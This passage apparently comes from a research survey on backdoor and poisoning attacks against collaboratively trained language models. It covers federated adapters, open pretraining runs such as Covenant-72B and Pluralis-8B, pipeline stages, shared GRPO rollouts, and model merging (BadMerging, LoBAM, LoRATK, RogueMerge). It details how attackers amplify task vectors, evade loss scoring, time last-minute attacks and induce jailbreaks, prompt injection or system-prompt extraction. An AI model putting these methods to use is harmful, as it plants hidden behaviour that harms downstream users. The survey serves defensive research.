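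Biswas and colleagues simulated this with 16 nodes, each with three neighbours. One attacker trained its adapter to refuse requests that contained a trigger. By the last of 24 rounds, the attack success rate at the worst affected honest node averaged 78% over three runs, compared with a refusal rate of 5% without an attacker. In one run with another model, a node reached 100%. The attack had almost no visible effect for the first twelve rounds, so an early check would have found nothing.

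In the CHORUS defence, each node runs two tests in parallel on its neighbours' adapters before averaging them, and rejects any adapter that fails either test.

The first test measures how readily an adapter imitates a refusal. The node writes 30 prompts, each with three worked examples and a question. One example contains a randomly chosen word and a refusal, and the question contains the same word. A backdoored adapter copies the refusal more often than a clean one, even though the word is not the attacker's trigger. The node flags the adapter if it refuses more than 25% of the prompts. All nodes that received the same adapter exchange their refusal rates and reject it if more than half of them flagged it, so one mistaken or dishonest result rarely decides the outcome.

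The second test looks for a refusal that the adapter has memorised. The node replaces the refusal in the worked example with a helpful answer and collects phrases that keep appearing in the adapter's responses. It shares these phrases with the other receivers. Each receiver then measures how much more likely a phrase y becomes when it appears in the prompt:

Δ(y) = average of [log P(y | prompt with y) − log P(y | prompt without y)]

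The logarithms are averages per token, a short piece of text that a language model processes as one unit. An adapter that has memorised the phrase already gives it a high probability, so showing the phrase makes little difference. The node therefore divides the sender's Δ by the Δ of its own adapter and rejects the sender if the ratio is below 0.1.

In one case, the attacker's refusal had a Δ of about 1.07 on the receiver's adapter and −0.08 on the attacker's, a ratio of −0.07. Across the runs with one to three attackers, malicious adapters had ratios of at most 0.024 and honest ones had ratios of at least 0.110. The threshold separates the two groups, but the lowest honest ratio is only slightly above it.

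The first test works immediately but weakens as the backdoor becomes established, with the attacker's average score falling from 93% in round 3 to 47% in round 24. The second test needs a few rounds to collect phrases. On LLaMA 2, the first test alone caught 90% of malicious adapters and the second caught 92%, while together they caught all of them. Combining the tests helped users less than these figures suggest, because either test alone already kept the attack success rate near 2%.

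Biswas and colleagues used two models and two datasets. The table shows the average ASR among the attacker's three neighbours and the loss on held-out examples. Lower is better for both.

| Model and dataset | ASR without defence | ASR with CHORUS | Loss without defence | Loss with CHORUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B, Alpaca | 48.2% | 1.9% | 1.236 | 1.238 |
| LLaMA 2 7B, Dolly | 53.0% | 0.2% | 1.372 | 1.365 |
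| Qwen3 8B, Alpaca | 62.6% | 2.2% | 1.375 | 1.384 |
| Qwen3 8B, Dolly | 60.0% | 0.0% | 1.486 | 1.497 |

CHORUS rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters. Its extra messages are tiny, but generating the test responses made training take three to four times as long.

Biswas and colleagues tested only refusal backdoors, and their first test counts refusals. Detecting a backdoor that causes harmful compliance or biased answers would need a different test. The second test relies on the receiver's own adapter being clean, so a node that has already absorbed the backdoor no longer has a clean adapter of its own to compare against.

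CHORUS also assumes an honest majority in every neighbourhood, which is a stronger condition than an honest majority overall. In this network, it means that no node may have more than one malicious neighbour. Biswas and colleagues placed two or three attackers so that this held, and CHORUS caught them all. If attackers were placed at random, two would share a neighbour 27% of the time, and with three attackers, at least two would share one 66% of the time. Such a pair could outvote the honest node in the first test, either to protect an accomplice or to get an honest adapter rejected. They could not stop the honest node from rejecting an accomplice through the second test, because each node makes that decision itself.

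In one experiment, the attacker knew everything about the first test, including the words that honest nodes had chosen, and trained its adapter to answer normally when those words appeared. By round 15, all three neighbours' scores were below 25%, so the first test would have let the attacker back in, but the second test still caught it. This was a single run, and the attacker did not try to evade the second test, for example by varying the wording of its refusals.

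### What each defence needs to know

| Defence | What it needs | Attack in the main tests | Tested against an attacker who knows it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-FedLLM | Labelled malicious adapters for the same base model, and a common starting adapter | 2 to 5 of 10 participants | No |
| FedGraph | Every participant's adapter, an honest majority, and attackers whose adapters are unusually alike | 4 of 10 participants | Only indirectly, with fewer attackers or less poisoned data |
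| ProtegoFed | Access to the training examples by their owners, and clean data as the largest group | 10% of examples at each of 25 honest participants | Yes, but the attack failed even without a defence |
| CHORUS | A clean adapter of one's own, an honest majority in every neighbourhood, and an attacker who wants refusals | 1 of 16 nodes | Yes, but the attacker knew only the first test |

These requirements also affect privacy. Safe-FedLLM and FedGraph inspect individual adapters, so an operator cannot use either defence with ordinary secure aggregation. ProtegoFed filters examples where they are stored, so the server could still receive the adapters as an encrypted sum, although it would see each participant's average gradient. With CHORUS, every neighbour receives a working adapter and can query it freely, including about the private documents used to train it.

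## Can strangers train one model together over the internet?

The organisations in the previous section adapt an existing base model, and they usually know who the other participants are. Training a base model from scratch takes far more computing power. The first groups to do this over the internet pooled machines from several places but admitted only approved participants. Two groups have since opened large runs to strangers, and in 2026 both reported working models.

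*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights that participants trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained in a data centre, scored 65.6%, and INTELLECT-1, from an earlier run with approved participants, scored 32.7%. The other open run, described in *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), produced Pluralis-8B over 40 days with 330 outside machines, most of which had consumer graphics cards.

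| Run | Weights | Training text | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | Approved participants |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | Anyone with a large enough server |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion tokens | Anyone whose machine passed the entry checks, up to about 60 at a time |

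In principle, anyone could help train Covenant-72B, but each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre processors. At least 70 participants contributed during the run, with an average of 16.9 in each round. One participant therefore supplied about 6% of the averaged update in a typical round. That share is closer to one hospital's in a group of ten than to one phone's in a group of millions, but unlike the hospitals, these participants had no contracts with one another.

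### How Covenant-72B checked contributions

Each participant held a full copy of the model, trained it for 30 steps, and sent a compressed update. A scoring system called Gauntlet then decided which updates to include. It runs on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays participants in tokens. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, had introduced Gauntlet in an open run for a smaller model with 1.2 billion weights. A computer called a validator does the scoring:

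1. It runs quick checks on many participants. These cover whether an update arrived on time and in the right format, and whether the sender's copy of the model matches the shared one.
2. It picks a few participants at random and measures the model's loss on a small sample of text before and after applying each one's update.
3. It repeats this measurement on text that it had assigned to that participant, and compares the two improvements.
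4. It ranks the tested participants against one another and updates a long-term rating for each, much as a chess federation updates players' ratings after a tournament.
5. It selects the participants with the best combined scores, up to 20 per round in Covenant-72B. The system scales their updates relative to the median norm and averages them.

If w stands for the shared weights, u for an update, D for the sample of text and β for a number that shrinks the update, the score in step 2 is

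score(u, D) = L(w, D) − L(w + β · u, D)

Suppose a participant's update lowers the loss on a random sample from 2.500 to 2.496, a score of 0.004, and the loss on their assigned text from 2.510 to 2.503, a score of 0.007. The larger improvement on the assigned text suggests that the participant trained on it. Someone who copies another participant's update should do no better on their own assigned text than on random text, so over many rounds the comparison is positive about as often as negative. Gauntlet keeps a running average of these results and multiplies the long-term rating by it, which brings a copier's combined score close to zero.

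Ratings are necessary because single scores are noisy. Even a participant who does the same thing every round can get very different scores from one round to the next. In the 1.2-billion-weight run, the validator could test only five participants per round, but it averaged updates from 15.

The scaling in step 5 guards against the oversized updates used in model replacement. If five updates have norms of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 50, the median is 1.1, and scaling reduces the last update to that norm. The attacker can still choose the update's direction.

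These checks make it hard to collect payment without doing useful work, but they are less suited to stopping an attacker who is willing to do the work. Gauntlet's payment formula squares the scores, so one strong participant earns more than several weak ones with the same hardware. But all selected updates count equally in the average, so an attacker who cares more about influence than money would do better to run three good participants than one excellent one. Those three would supply about 18% of the selected updates in an average Covenant round.

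Training this way also requires trusting the validator. In the smaller run, a single validator, the one that had deposited the most tokens as security, supplied the list of selected participants.

### Could the score reveal a rare trigger?

The score would probably not detect a backdoor with a rare trigger, though this is inferred from the formula rather than from an experiment. The score measures average loss on ordinary text, where such a trigger almost never appears. If a fraction f of passages contain the trigger, and the backdoor raises the loss on those passages by h, the average loss rises by f · h. With a trigger in one passage out of 100 million and an increase of 10, the average rises by 0.0000001, whereas the honest update in the example above scored 0.004. Most samples would not contain the trigger at all, so the triggered behaviour would not affect the score.

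The attacker must still get poisoned documents into the training data, but may need very few. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If the number of documents needed stays about the same, a longer training run gives no extra protection.

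In Covenant-72B, each participant processed about 11.8 million tokens per round (192 × 2,048 × 30). Even if each of 250 poisoned documents filled the model's 2,048-token window, they would total 512,000 tokens, or about 4% of one participant's work in one round. An attacker could spread them over hundreds of rounds and train on its assigned text the rest of the time. It could also use extra hardware to make up for any loss in score, because participants who process more text tend to get better ratings.

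Averaging updates from equal amounts of text has roughly the same effect as training on one large batch. It therefore dilutes the poison in much the same way as the clean text in each batch did in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Compression is a more important difference from those experiments. Covenant's participants sent only 64 of every 4,096 values in an update and saved the rest for later rounds, which could delay or blur a weak signal. Covenant-72B is also more than five times as large as the largest model that Souly and colleagues tested, so the figure of 250 may not apply exactly.

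Lidin and colleagues acknowledge in the Gauntlet paper that the scoring could miss malicious behaviour, and warn that one bad update could do damage before the participant's rating falls. Scaling limits that damage but does little about malicious behaviour that the scoring misses.

### Giving each participant a slice of the model

Pluralis-8B was trained differently, using a system called Agora that splits a model's layers into consecutive stages. Each machine holds only one stage. It receives activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes) from the stage before, processes them, and returns the result for the next stage. This method, called pipeline parallelism, lets people with a single graphics card help train a model too large for that card.

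Pluralis-8B had seven stages. The company Pluralis ran the first and last itself, and outsiders could join only the middle five. Several machines held a copy of each middle stage, typically four from Pluralis and about 12 from contributors. The machines periodically averaged their weights, a twentieth at a time. Only Pluralis machines computed the averages, so contributors could send bad values but could not falsify the average that everyone else received.

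A service called the Authorizer controlled entry. It checked that a machine was fast enough, that other machines could reach it, that its owner had logged in, and that it was running an unmodified copy of the software. Admitted machines received a short-lived signed credential, which the operator could refuse to renew. During the run, more than 3.3 million requests came from 612 internet addresses, 208 of which were admitted at least once. Nearly all the rejected requests were malformed or arrived when the run was full.

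None of these entry checks examines the weights a contributor later sends. The software check is the most relevant to poisoning, but verifying a program on an attacker's own computer is hard without trusted hardware such as the enclaves described earlier. The check matters here because each machine's influence on the average is proportional to the number of examples it has processed, and the machine's own software keeps that count.

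### A backdoor from one middle stage

A participant who holds only a middle stage of the model sees neither the text going in nor the answers coming out, so they cannot add poisoned examples. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a participant can still plant a backdoor during post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a useful assistant or specialist.

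Before the shared training begins, the attacker takes a public copy of the starting model, freezes every stage except the one it will control, and trains that stage until the model answers harmful requests that contain a trigger word and refuses those without it. The attacker then subtracts the stage's original weights from its trained weights to get a task vector. During the shared training, the attacker adds a small part of this vector to its stage at intervals, so that the model adjusts gradually and still learns its intended task.

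Ersoy and colleagues tested this on a LLaMA 3.2 model with one billion weights, divided into four stages, while it trained on conversations about finance. With the trigger, the finished model answered 94% of harmful requests. A model trained without an attack answered about 20%, because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. The loss on held-out finance examples was almost the same with and without the attack, so an operator monitoring it would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

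Additional safety training at the end did not reliably remove the backdoor, which still worked on more than 60% of harmful requests. When the attacker instead added the whole vector at the start, the safety training erased it.

The attack would be harder to carry out against a run like Pluralis-8B. In the experiment, the attacker held the only copy of its stage. If 16 machines hold copies of a stage and count equally, averaging reduces one machine's change to a sixteenth. The attacker could repeat the change at about 137 averages, since Agora averaged each weight about once every 400 steps and outsiders could take part for 55,000 steps. But the attacker also needs the complete starting model to prepare its vector. Agora gives each contributor only one stage, and the other stages keep changing when a model is trained from scratch. The attack better fits the case Ersoy and colleagues studied,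 where strangers fine-tune a public model together.

They did not test a defence. One possible defence is to repeat some of a participant's work and compare the results. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes an open pipeline system in which validators do this without telling participants when they are being watched. The validator processes the same data and measures how closely its activations match the ones the participant submitted. Unlike a loss score, this test can reveal a change that doesn't worsen the model's performance on ordinary text. But it must allow for small differences between honest participants' machines, and an attacker who adds its vector in small enough portions might stay within that margin.

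### Poisoned answers in shared reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model tries to solve problems and training makes its successful answers more likely. Participants can share this work by exchanging answers as plain text, which takes much less bandwidth than exchanging weights. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studied attacks on a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

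For each question, GRPO collects a group of answers and gives each a reward r, here 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. It then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one of four answers is correct, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7. Training then makes every word in that answer more likely, including words that did not help make it correct. An attacker can therefore write a correct answer, insert unwanted material, and have other participants' models learn both.

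Blagoev and colleagues trained four copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights, and the attacker controlled one of them. They measured the attack success rate as the share of answers from the other three copies that contained the unwanted behaviour.

| What the attacker inserted | Result without a defence | Word-probability check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase | Almost 100% within about 40 rounds | Stopped it | Stopped it |
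| A false sum | About 90% | Did not stop it | Attack worked until about round 50, then faded |
| Code that loads the attacker's library | Over 50% | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Needlessly long reasoning | Answers more than twice as long | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

In the word-probability check, each participant runs incoming answers through its own copy of the model and rejects any with a token outside the 50 most likely at that point. The check requires everyone to have the same model. It missed the false sum because a small model assigns a reasonably high probability to a wrong digit, and it missed the long answers because the model had generated them.

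The other defence uses a separate model, with 14 billion weights, to judge each answer and cancels the reward if the judge finds a problem. This judge accepted only 1.5% of sampled answers with false sums and 3.8% of those with the inserted phrase, but it also rejected about a quarter of the good answers. A judge with 32 billion weights accepted 96% of the good answers but also 37% of those with the phrase, possibly because it mainly checked the mathematics. According to the paper's abstract, the defences prevented everything except the long answers, but for the judge this is true only if one ignores the first 50 rounds of the false-sum attack.

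These attacks are less stealthy than most of the backdoors described so far. The phrase appears in ordinary answers without a trigger, so anyone who reads a few would notice it. The library is more worrying, because it could work normally until the model is in wide use and then become malicious. Blagoev and colleagues did not test attackers who know about the defences and write answers designed to fool the judge.

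An attack's success also depends on how participants divide the questions. An attacker with a very small share of the answers fails when everyone answers the same questions. If each participant answers its own questions instead, the attacker controls the entire group of answers that GRPO compares with the poisoned one. In that setup, the false-sum attack lost little strength as the attacker's share fell.

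### Combining random checks with fading

Repeating every participant's work would catch most cheating but would take about as much computation as doing the training alone. In *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) propose checking only 10% of steps and relying on honest training to gradually remove whatever the checks miss. They call this absorption, the same fading that limits backdoors in federated learning.

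In their model, the owner gives each training step to one randomly chosen trainer. Let p be the chance that this trainer is malicious, q = 1 − p the chance that it is honest, and τ the number of malicious steps needed to plant a backdoor. In the attacker's best case, honest steps in between do not undo its progress, and the expected wait is

τ / p

In its worst case, a single honest step wipes out all progress, so the malicious steps must be consecutive:

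(1 − p^τ) / (q · p^τ)

Suppose 10% of selections are malicious and a backdoor takes three malicious steps. The first formula gives an average wait of 3 / 0.1 = 30 steps, while the second, which requires the malicious steps to be consecutive, gives 0.999 / 0.0009 = 1,110. The second wait grows quickly, from an average of 10 steps for one malicious step to 110 for two in a row and 1,110 for three.

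Once planted, the backdoor lasts until enough honest steps occur in a row. For an image classifier, Seddik and colleagues estimated that planting took two malicious steps and that the backdoor survived up to 27 honest ones. If 10% of selections are malicious, their formulas imply that the backdoor would last 181 steps on average and return 10 to 100 steps after it disappears. It would be active between 64% and 95% of the time, so honest steps alone are not an adequate defense.

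Random checks add little protection by themselves. If the owner checks 10% of steps and a check catches 90% of malicious ones, a malicious step still has a 91% chance of going undetected. In the three-step example, the expected waits rise from 30 to 33 steps and from 1,110 to about 1,460. The main protection comes from penalties, because the owner selects a trainer less often each time it is caught.

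Seddik and colleagues tested the whole scheme on a small image model with 100 simulated trainers, half of them malicious. After 10,000 steps, the attack succeeded 7.20% of the time, compared with 99.52% without checks, and accuracy on ordinary pictures did not fall. The checks added less than 3% to the running time, assuming that checking a step takes 30% as long as performing it.

The penalties take time to work, though. In the test, each time a trainer was caught, its chance of being selected fell by a fifth, an average reduction of 0.4% across a group of 50. In shorter runs of 1,000 steps in which half the trainers were malicious, the attack stayed close to full strength despite the checks.

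This favors an attacker who knows when training will end. The attacker can behave honestly until the last 30 steps and then attack whenever the owner selects it. In the three-step example, if progress is kept, the chance that three malicious steps get through is 59% without checks and 52% with them. If the steps must be consecutive, the chance is only about 2.5% even without checks. Seddik and colleagues acknowledge that a last-minute attack would get around absorption, and assume the owner keeps the end date secret.

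That would be difficult in an open run. Covenant's participants applied the learning-rate schedule on their own machines, and near the end they switched to a different, higher-quality mixture of text, a strong hint that training was almost over. The end of Pluralis-8B's run would have been harder to predict, because its schedule was set for 154,900 steps but the run stopped after 60,000. An owner could also continue training privately after the strangers leave, as Covenant's organisers did with 14.8 billion tokens of fine-tuning. This prevents an attacker from acting last, but the backdoor in the experiment by Ersoy and colleagues survived safety training, so a clean final phase may not be enough.

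The penalties also assume a fixed group of trainers. In a permissionless run, a trainer with a bad record could return under a new identity unless joining is expensive or newcomers start with little influence.

Checking seems to take a manageable amount of computing power. Repeating 10% of the work in Covenant-72B would have taken about as much as 1.7 of its average 16.9 participants supplied. But a validator can repeat a step only if it has the exact instructions the participant was supposed to follow. Gauntlet lets participants process extra text and adjust their training settings, and rewards them when this improves the model. To use random checks, its operators would have to restrict some of these choices or require participants to record all of them.

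## How does a backdoor survive model merging?

People merge models mainly because it takes little compute and because one merged model can replace several specialised ones. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) reports that a general image model averaged 59.1% accuracy on six tasks, and that merging in one fine-tuned module per task raised this to between 75.0% and 84.5%, depending on the merging method.

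People share many modules that others can merge. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRATK*, found 4,543 adapters for four popular language models on Hugging Face in May 2025, and 95% of these adapters used LoRA. A search of the whole site for "LoRA" gave more than 36,000 results. These figures don't measure how often people merge modules, but merging also seems to be common. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *RogueMerge*, report that merged models consistently top the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, and that companies now offer merging as a service. They also cite a Japanese-language mathematics model built by merging other people's fine-tuned models from Hugging Face.

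### The attacker's problem

People choose modules that do a job well, so an attacker publishes a useful module with a backdoor in it and waits for someone to merge it. The attacker contributes only one task vector, τₐ, and someone else picks the coefficients and the other modules.

The other modules matter less than one might expect. In the BadMerging experiments, task vectors for different tasks had an average cosine similarity of 0.042, so they were almost at right angles. Modules from honest contributors therefore mostly change the model in ways that neither help nor hurt the backdoor. When Zhang and colleagues let their attacker see all the other modules in advance, the attack success rate (ASR) rose only from 98.1% to 100%.

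The coefficient is a bigger problem for the attacker. Suppose a backdoor has a strength of 4.0 in the module and needs at least 1.5 to fire. Task arithmetic, the weighted sum described earlier, often uses a coefficient of 0.3, which leaves a strength of 1.2, too little to fire. If the attacker doubles the strength beforehand, 2.4 is left and the backdoor fires. Plain averaging uses a coefficient of one divided by the number of modules, so the doubled backdoor would survive a merge of five modules (1.6) but not of six (1.33).

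This is the same trick as model replacement in federated learning, where the attacker multiplies its update to cancel the averaging. But a published module also has to work on its own, where no averaging shrinks its changes. Doubling the whole task vector would double the useful changes too, which could hurt the performance that makes people want the module. The example is only a rough guide, because a real network's behavior doesn't change in simple proportion to its weights.

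Ordinary backdoors lose most of their effect when models are merged. Zhang and colleagues tested four older attacks on image classifiers, all with an attack success rate of at least 89% in the attacker's own module. After a merge with five honest modules, the best of the four reached at most 28%. The simplest, which trains on pictures with a patch added, reached at most 5%.

### What TIES and DARE do to a backdoor

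Simple addition lets modules interfere with one another, so some merging methods alter the task vectors before adding them. These changes can weaken or strengthen a backdoor.

TIES sets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero, chooses a sign for each weight according to whether the positive or the negative changes are larger in total, and then averages only the changes with that sign.

Suppose the attacker's module changes one weight by +0.50, while three honest modules change it by −0.10, −0.20 and −0.10. In a plain sum with a coefficient of 0.3, the weight moves by 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03. TIES instead compares the positive total, 0.50, with the negative total, 0.40, and discards the three honest changes because the negative total is smaller. The weight then moves by 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.15, five times as far. If the attacker's change had been +0.30, TIES would have discarded it instead. A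 backdoor made of many tiny changes could disappear even earlier, in the first step.

DARE, short for "drop and rescale", sets a random share of the changes in each task vector to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it drops 90% of the changes, it multiplies the others by ten. When a backdoor of strength 4.0 is spread evenly over 400 weights, about 40 of its changes remain at ten times their original size, so its strength stays close to 4.0. If the same backdoor depends on only four weights, DARE has a 66% chance of removing all four changes.

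Neither TIES nor a plain weighted sum was designed as a defence, and TIES has had mixed effects on backdoors. It reduced the attack success rate of the simple patch backdoor from 5.0% to 2.0%. In the RogueMerge tests on language models, however, a backdoor made with the LoBAM attack succeeded 13% of the time after a plain weighted sum and 26% after TIES.

### BadMerging: a trigger that works at every coefficient

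BadMerging was the first attack designed for merging. It targets CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by choosing the class name that matches it most closely. Fine-tuning changes only the part of CLIP that processes pictures.

The attack relies on how the merged model changes with the coefficient. At a coefficient of 0, the merged model contains nothing from the attacker. At 1, the attacker's module largely determines what happens to a picture with the trigger. As the coefficient rises from 0 to 1, the picture's features (the numbers the model uses to represent it) move gradually from one position to the other, so a trigger that works at both 0 and 1 will probably also work in between.

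The attacker therefore first searches for a trigger, a small patch that pushes the unmodified base model towards the chosen class whatever else is in the picture. It then fine-tunes the module to respond to the same patch. In the earlier example, suppose the patch has a strength of 1.6 on the base model and 4.0 on the module. A coefficient of 0.3 gives roughly 0.7 × 1.6 + 0.3 × 4.0 = 2.32, and no coefficient between 0 and 1 gives less than 1.6.

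But the boundary between two classes is curved, so a point between two points in the chosen class can still fall outside it. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues also train the module on random mixtures of the features from the two ends.

The attack needs both a specially chosen patch and special training to work reliably. In a merge of six modules by task arithmetic, the attack success rate (ASR) was 18.2% with the patch alone, 21.8% with the training alone, and 98.1% with both. Across five merging methods and two choices of attacker module, the full attack's ASR was at least 96%, and average accuracy on ordinary pictures changed by less than 0.2 percentage points.

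The attacker can also target someone else's task. In one test, the malicious module recognised everyday objects, and another contributor's honest module recognised traffic signs. The merged model classified 93% to 99% of other traffic signs with the patch as stop signs, depending on the merging method. Checking the traffic-sign module would not have revealed the backdoor, which came from the object module. The attacker needed a few pictures of stop signs but not the traffic-sign module or its data. This works because every module keeps the same text part of CLIP, so the words "stop sign" have the same representation in all of them.

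Adding more modules weakened the attack only a little. With eight modules, the attack success rate (ASR) was 92.5% against the attacker's own task and 93.8% against another contributor's. The ASR was 8 to 10 percentage points lower for a version of CLIP with about three times as many weights.

### LoBAM: amplifying only the malicious part

BadMerging assumes that the attacker can fine-tune every weight. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoBAM*, repeated the attack with LoRA on the larger CLIP model and found that its success rate fell from 98.6% to between 47% and 59%, depending on the rank. This is probably because LoRA changes the model much less. Measured over all weights, the fully fine-tuned malicious model was at a distance of 129 from the base model, compared with 5.3 for the rank-8 LoRA version.

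LoBAM makes up for this by amplification, but only of the changes that serve the attack. The attacker fine-tunes two copies of the base model, one on clean data and one with the backdoor. The difference between them should contain mostly the backdoor, so the attacker multiplies that difference by a number k and adds it to the clean copy:

θ(upload) = θ(clean) + k · (θ(malicious) − θ(clean))

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in the clean copy and 0.54 in the malicious copy. With k = 3, the attacker triples the 0.01 difference between the copies and uploads 0.53 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.56. After merging at a coefficient of 0.3, the malicious part of the change is 0.009, instead of 0.003 without scaling, while the useful part is still 0.009.

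Yin and colleagues merged six modules in three combinations. LoBAM's attack success rate was between 95% and 100% with plain averaging, task arithmetic and TIES, and between 71% and 90% with AdaMerging, which learns the merging coefficients from unlabelled examples. In the same tests, the success rate of BadMerging with LoRA was between 10% and 66%.

The paper also reports that multiplying all the malicious model's weights by more than two leaves the ASR below 1%. But this also scales the weights inherited from the base model, which would damage almost any network. The test does not show what would happen if an attacker doubled only the task vector, as in the example with strengths of 4.0 and 8.0.

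Amplification can also make a module easier to notice, depending on how far the other modules are from the base model. At one tested strength, the amplified module was at a distance of 57, while honest modules made with full fine-tuning were at about 62, so a check on distance would not have flagged it. If all the honest contributors use LoRA, their modules are probably much closer to the base model, and one at 57 could stand out. Yin and colleagues tested that situation and found an attack success rate of at least 98%, but they did not measure whether the module could be detected.

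### LoRATK: one backdoor adapter for many useful ones

In LoRATK, the attacker does the merging. They train a single backdoor adapter, download other people's useful adapters, merge the backdoor into each one and publish the results. Making each new malicious adapter then takes only some arithmetic, with no further training. The attacker also chooses the merging coefficients, so they can check that the backdoor works before anyone downloads the file.

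Liu and colleagues argue that this solves a problem for attackers. Few people would install a complete language model from an unknown source when well-known companies give theirs away. People are more willing to try a small adapter that makes a model better at a particular job or has it play a fictional character. Many users run the adapter on their own computers, where no company monitors the output.

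Adding the two adapters directly gave uneven results, so the attack relies on where in the network the backdoor is stored. A language model's layers contain attention parts, which move information between words, and feed-forward parts, which process each position separately. In an earlier study, *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, the same group (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) removed different parts of a backdoored mathematics adapter. Removing the feed-forward part cut the share of relevant answers containing the attacker's chosen word from 92.5% to 35%, without making the adapter worse at mathematics. In LoRATK, the attacker therefore trains a backdoor adapter that changes only the feed-forward parts. Many useful adapters change only attention, so the backdoor hardly overlaps with them.

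The table shows the averages for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent.

| Task | Score of useful adapter alone | Score after simple merge | ASR after simple merge | Score after feed-forward merge | ASR after feed-forward merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | 87.5 | 85.9 | 55.3 | 84.8 | 95.8 |
| Medical questions | 65.0 | 60.2 | 84.8 | 62.7 | 98.0 |
| Programming | 43.7 | 18.6 | 96.4 | 34.9 | 99.6 |

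The malicious adapters for the two kinds of questions were almost as good as the originals, and few users would notice the difference. The programming adapter lost a fifth of its score, so anyone who compared it with the original would prefer the original. The feed-forward merge did worse on a Mistral model, where its attack success rate on commonsense questions was 83% and its programming score fell from 34.3% to 19.7%. Liu and colleagues also point out that adapters with this combination of parts are rare, so a platform could flag them, although a variant of the attack produces a more common combination.

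A user who merges such an adapter with others dilutes the backdoor again, by a coefficient the attacker did not choose.

### Why language models are harder to attack

A weakened backdoor may still be enough to change a classifier's output, because a classifier chooses only one label. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Suppose the attacker wants a 20-token output and, after merging, each token has a 90% chance of being right. The chance of getting all 20 right is only 12%. At 99% per token, it would be 82%.

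Merge Hijacking, a 2025 attack described by Zhang, He and colleagues, tries to backdoor merged language models. The attacker isolates the malicious change much as LoBAM does, by subtracting a clean model from a backdoored one. The attacker then adds that change to a copy of the base model and fine-tunes the result on a mixture of useful and malicious examples. The module therefore adapts to the backdoor during fine-tuning, whereas LoBAM adds the backdoor after the module is finished.

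In the RogueMerge tests, neither attack was reliable. Merge Hijacking worked perfectly in the attacker's own module, but its ASR was 0% after merging. The test required the model to output a particular web address exactly, so even a small error counted as a failure. The test also used a rival group's version of the attack, though that group reports that adjusting the attack to each goal made little difference.

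### RogueMerge: training against the worst merge

RogueMerge, from June 2026, has the same lead author as BadMerging. LoBAM and Merge Hijacking create a fixed malicious change and hope that it survives. RogueMerge simulates many possible merges during training and adjusts the module until the attack works in all of them:

minimise over τₐ: average over λ of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ δ of L(θ₀ + λ · τₐ + ε) ]

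L is the loss on the attacker's examples, which is low when the merged model does what the attacker wants. The vector ε stands for the interference from the other modules, and δ limits its size. Each training step has three parts:

1. Pick a random coefficient λ from the usual range.
2. Find the interference ε, within the limit, that would do the most damage to the attack.
3. Adjust the module so that the attack works in spite of it.

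In the simple example, a backdoor needs a strength of 1.5 to fire. If the coefficient may be as low as 0.25 and interference may subtract 0.5, the module needs a strength of (1.5 + 0.5) / 0.25 = 8.0. In a real network, the attacker can also train for weights at which interference weakens the backdoor less, as well as increasing its strength.

Searching for the worst interference works much better than adding random noise. A model has billions of weights, so a random change to them almost never points in the few directions that affect the attack. When Zhang and colleagues used random noise, one of their attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time, compared with 78% for the full method.

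The module must also work on prompts that the attacker has never seen, so RogueMerge penalises modules whose loss rises sharply when the numerical representation of a prompt shifts slightly. For an attack that makes the merged model comply with harmful requests, ordinary fine-tuning on malicious examples had an ASR of 4% after merging. Simulating the worst merge raised it to 42%, and adding the penalty raised it to 76%. Other terms in the loss keep the module performing its official task well, both on its own and after the simulated merges.

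### What RogueMerge achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested four aims:

- **Backdoor:** the model outputs a fixed text when the prompt contains a trigger.
- **Prompt injection:** the model follows instructions hidden in the material it is working on and ignores the user's.
- **Jailbreaking:** the model complies with harmful requests that it should refuse.
- **System prompt extraction:** the model reveals the confidential instructions that its operator has given it.

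Only the first is strictly a backdoor. The other three make the merged model more vulnerable to existing attacks and need no trigger in the main tests.

The researchers produced more than 170 merged models with six merging algorithms: task arithmetic, TIES, DARE, DELLA, AIM and Model Breadcrumbs. The standard test used LLaMA 3 8B as the base model. The attacker supplied a module for following instructions, and honest contributors supplied modules for mathematics, other languages and medicine. For jailbreaking, an honest contributor also supplied a module that trained the model to refuse harmful requests.

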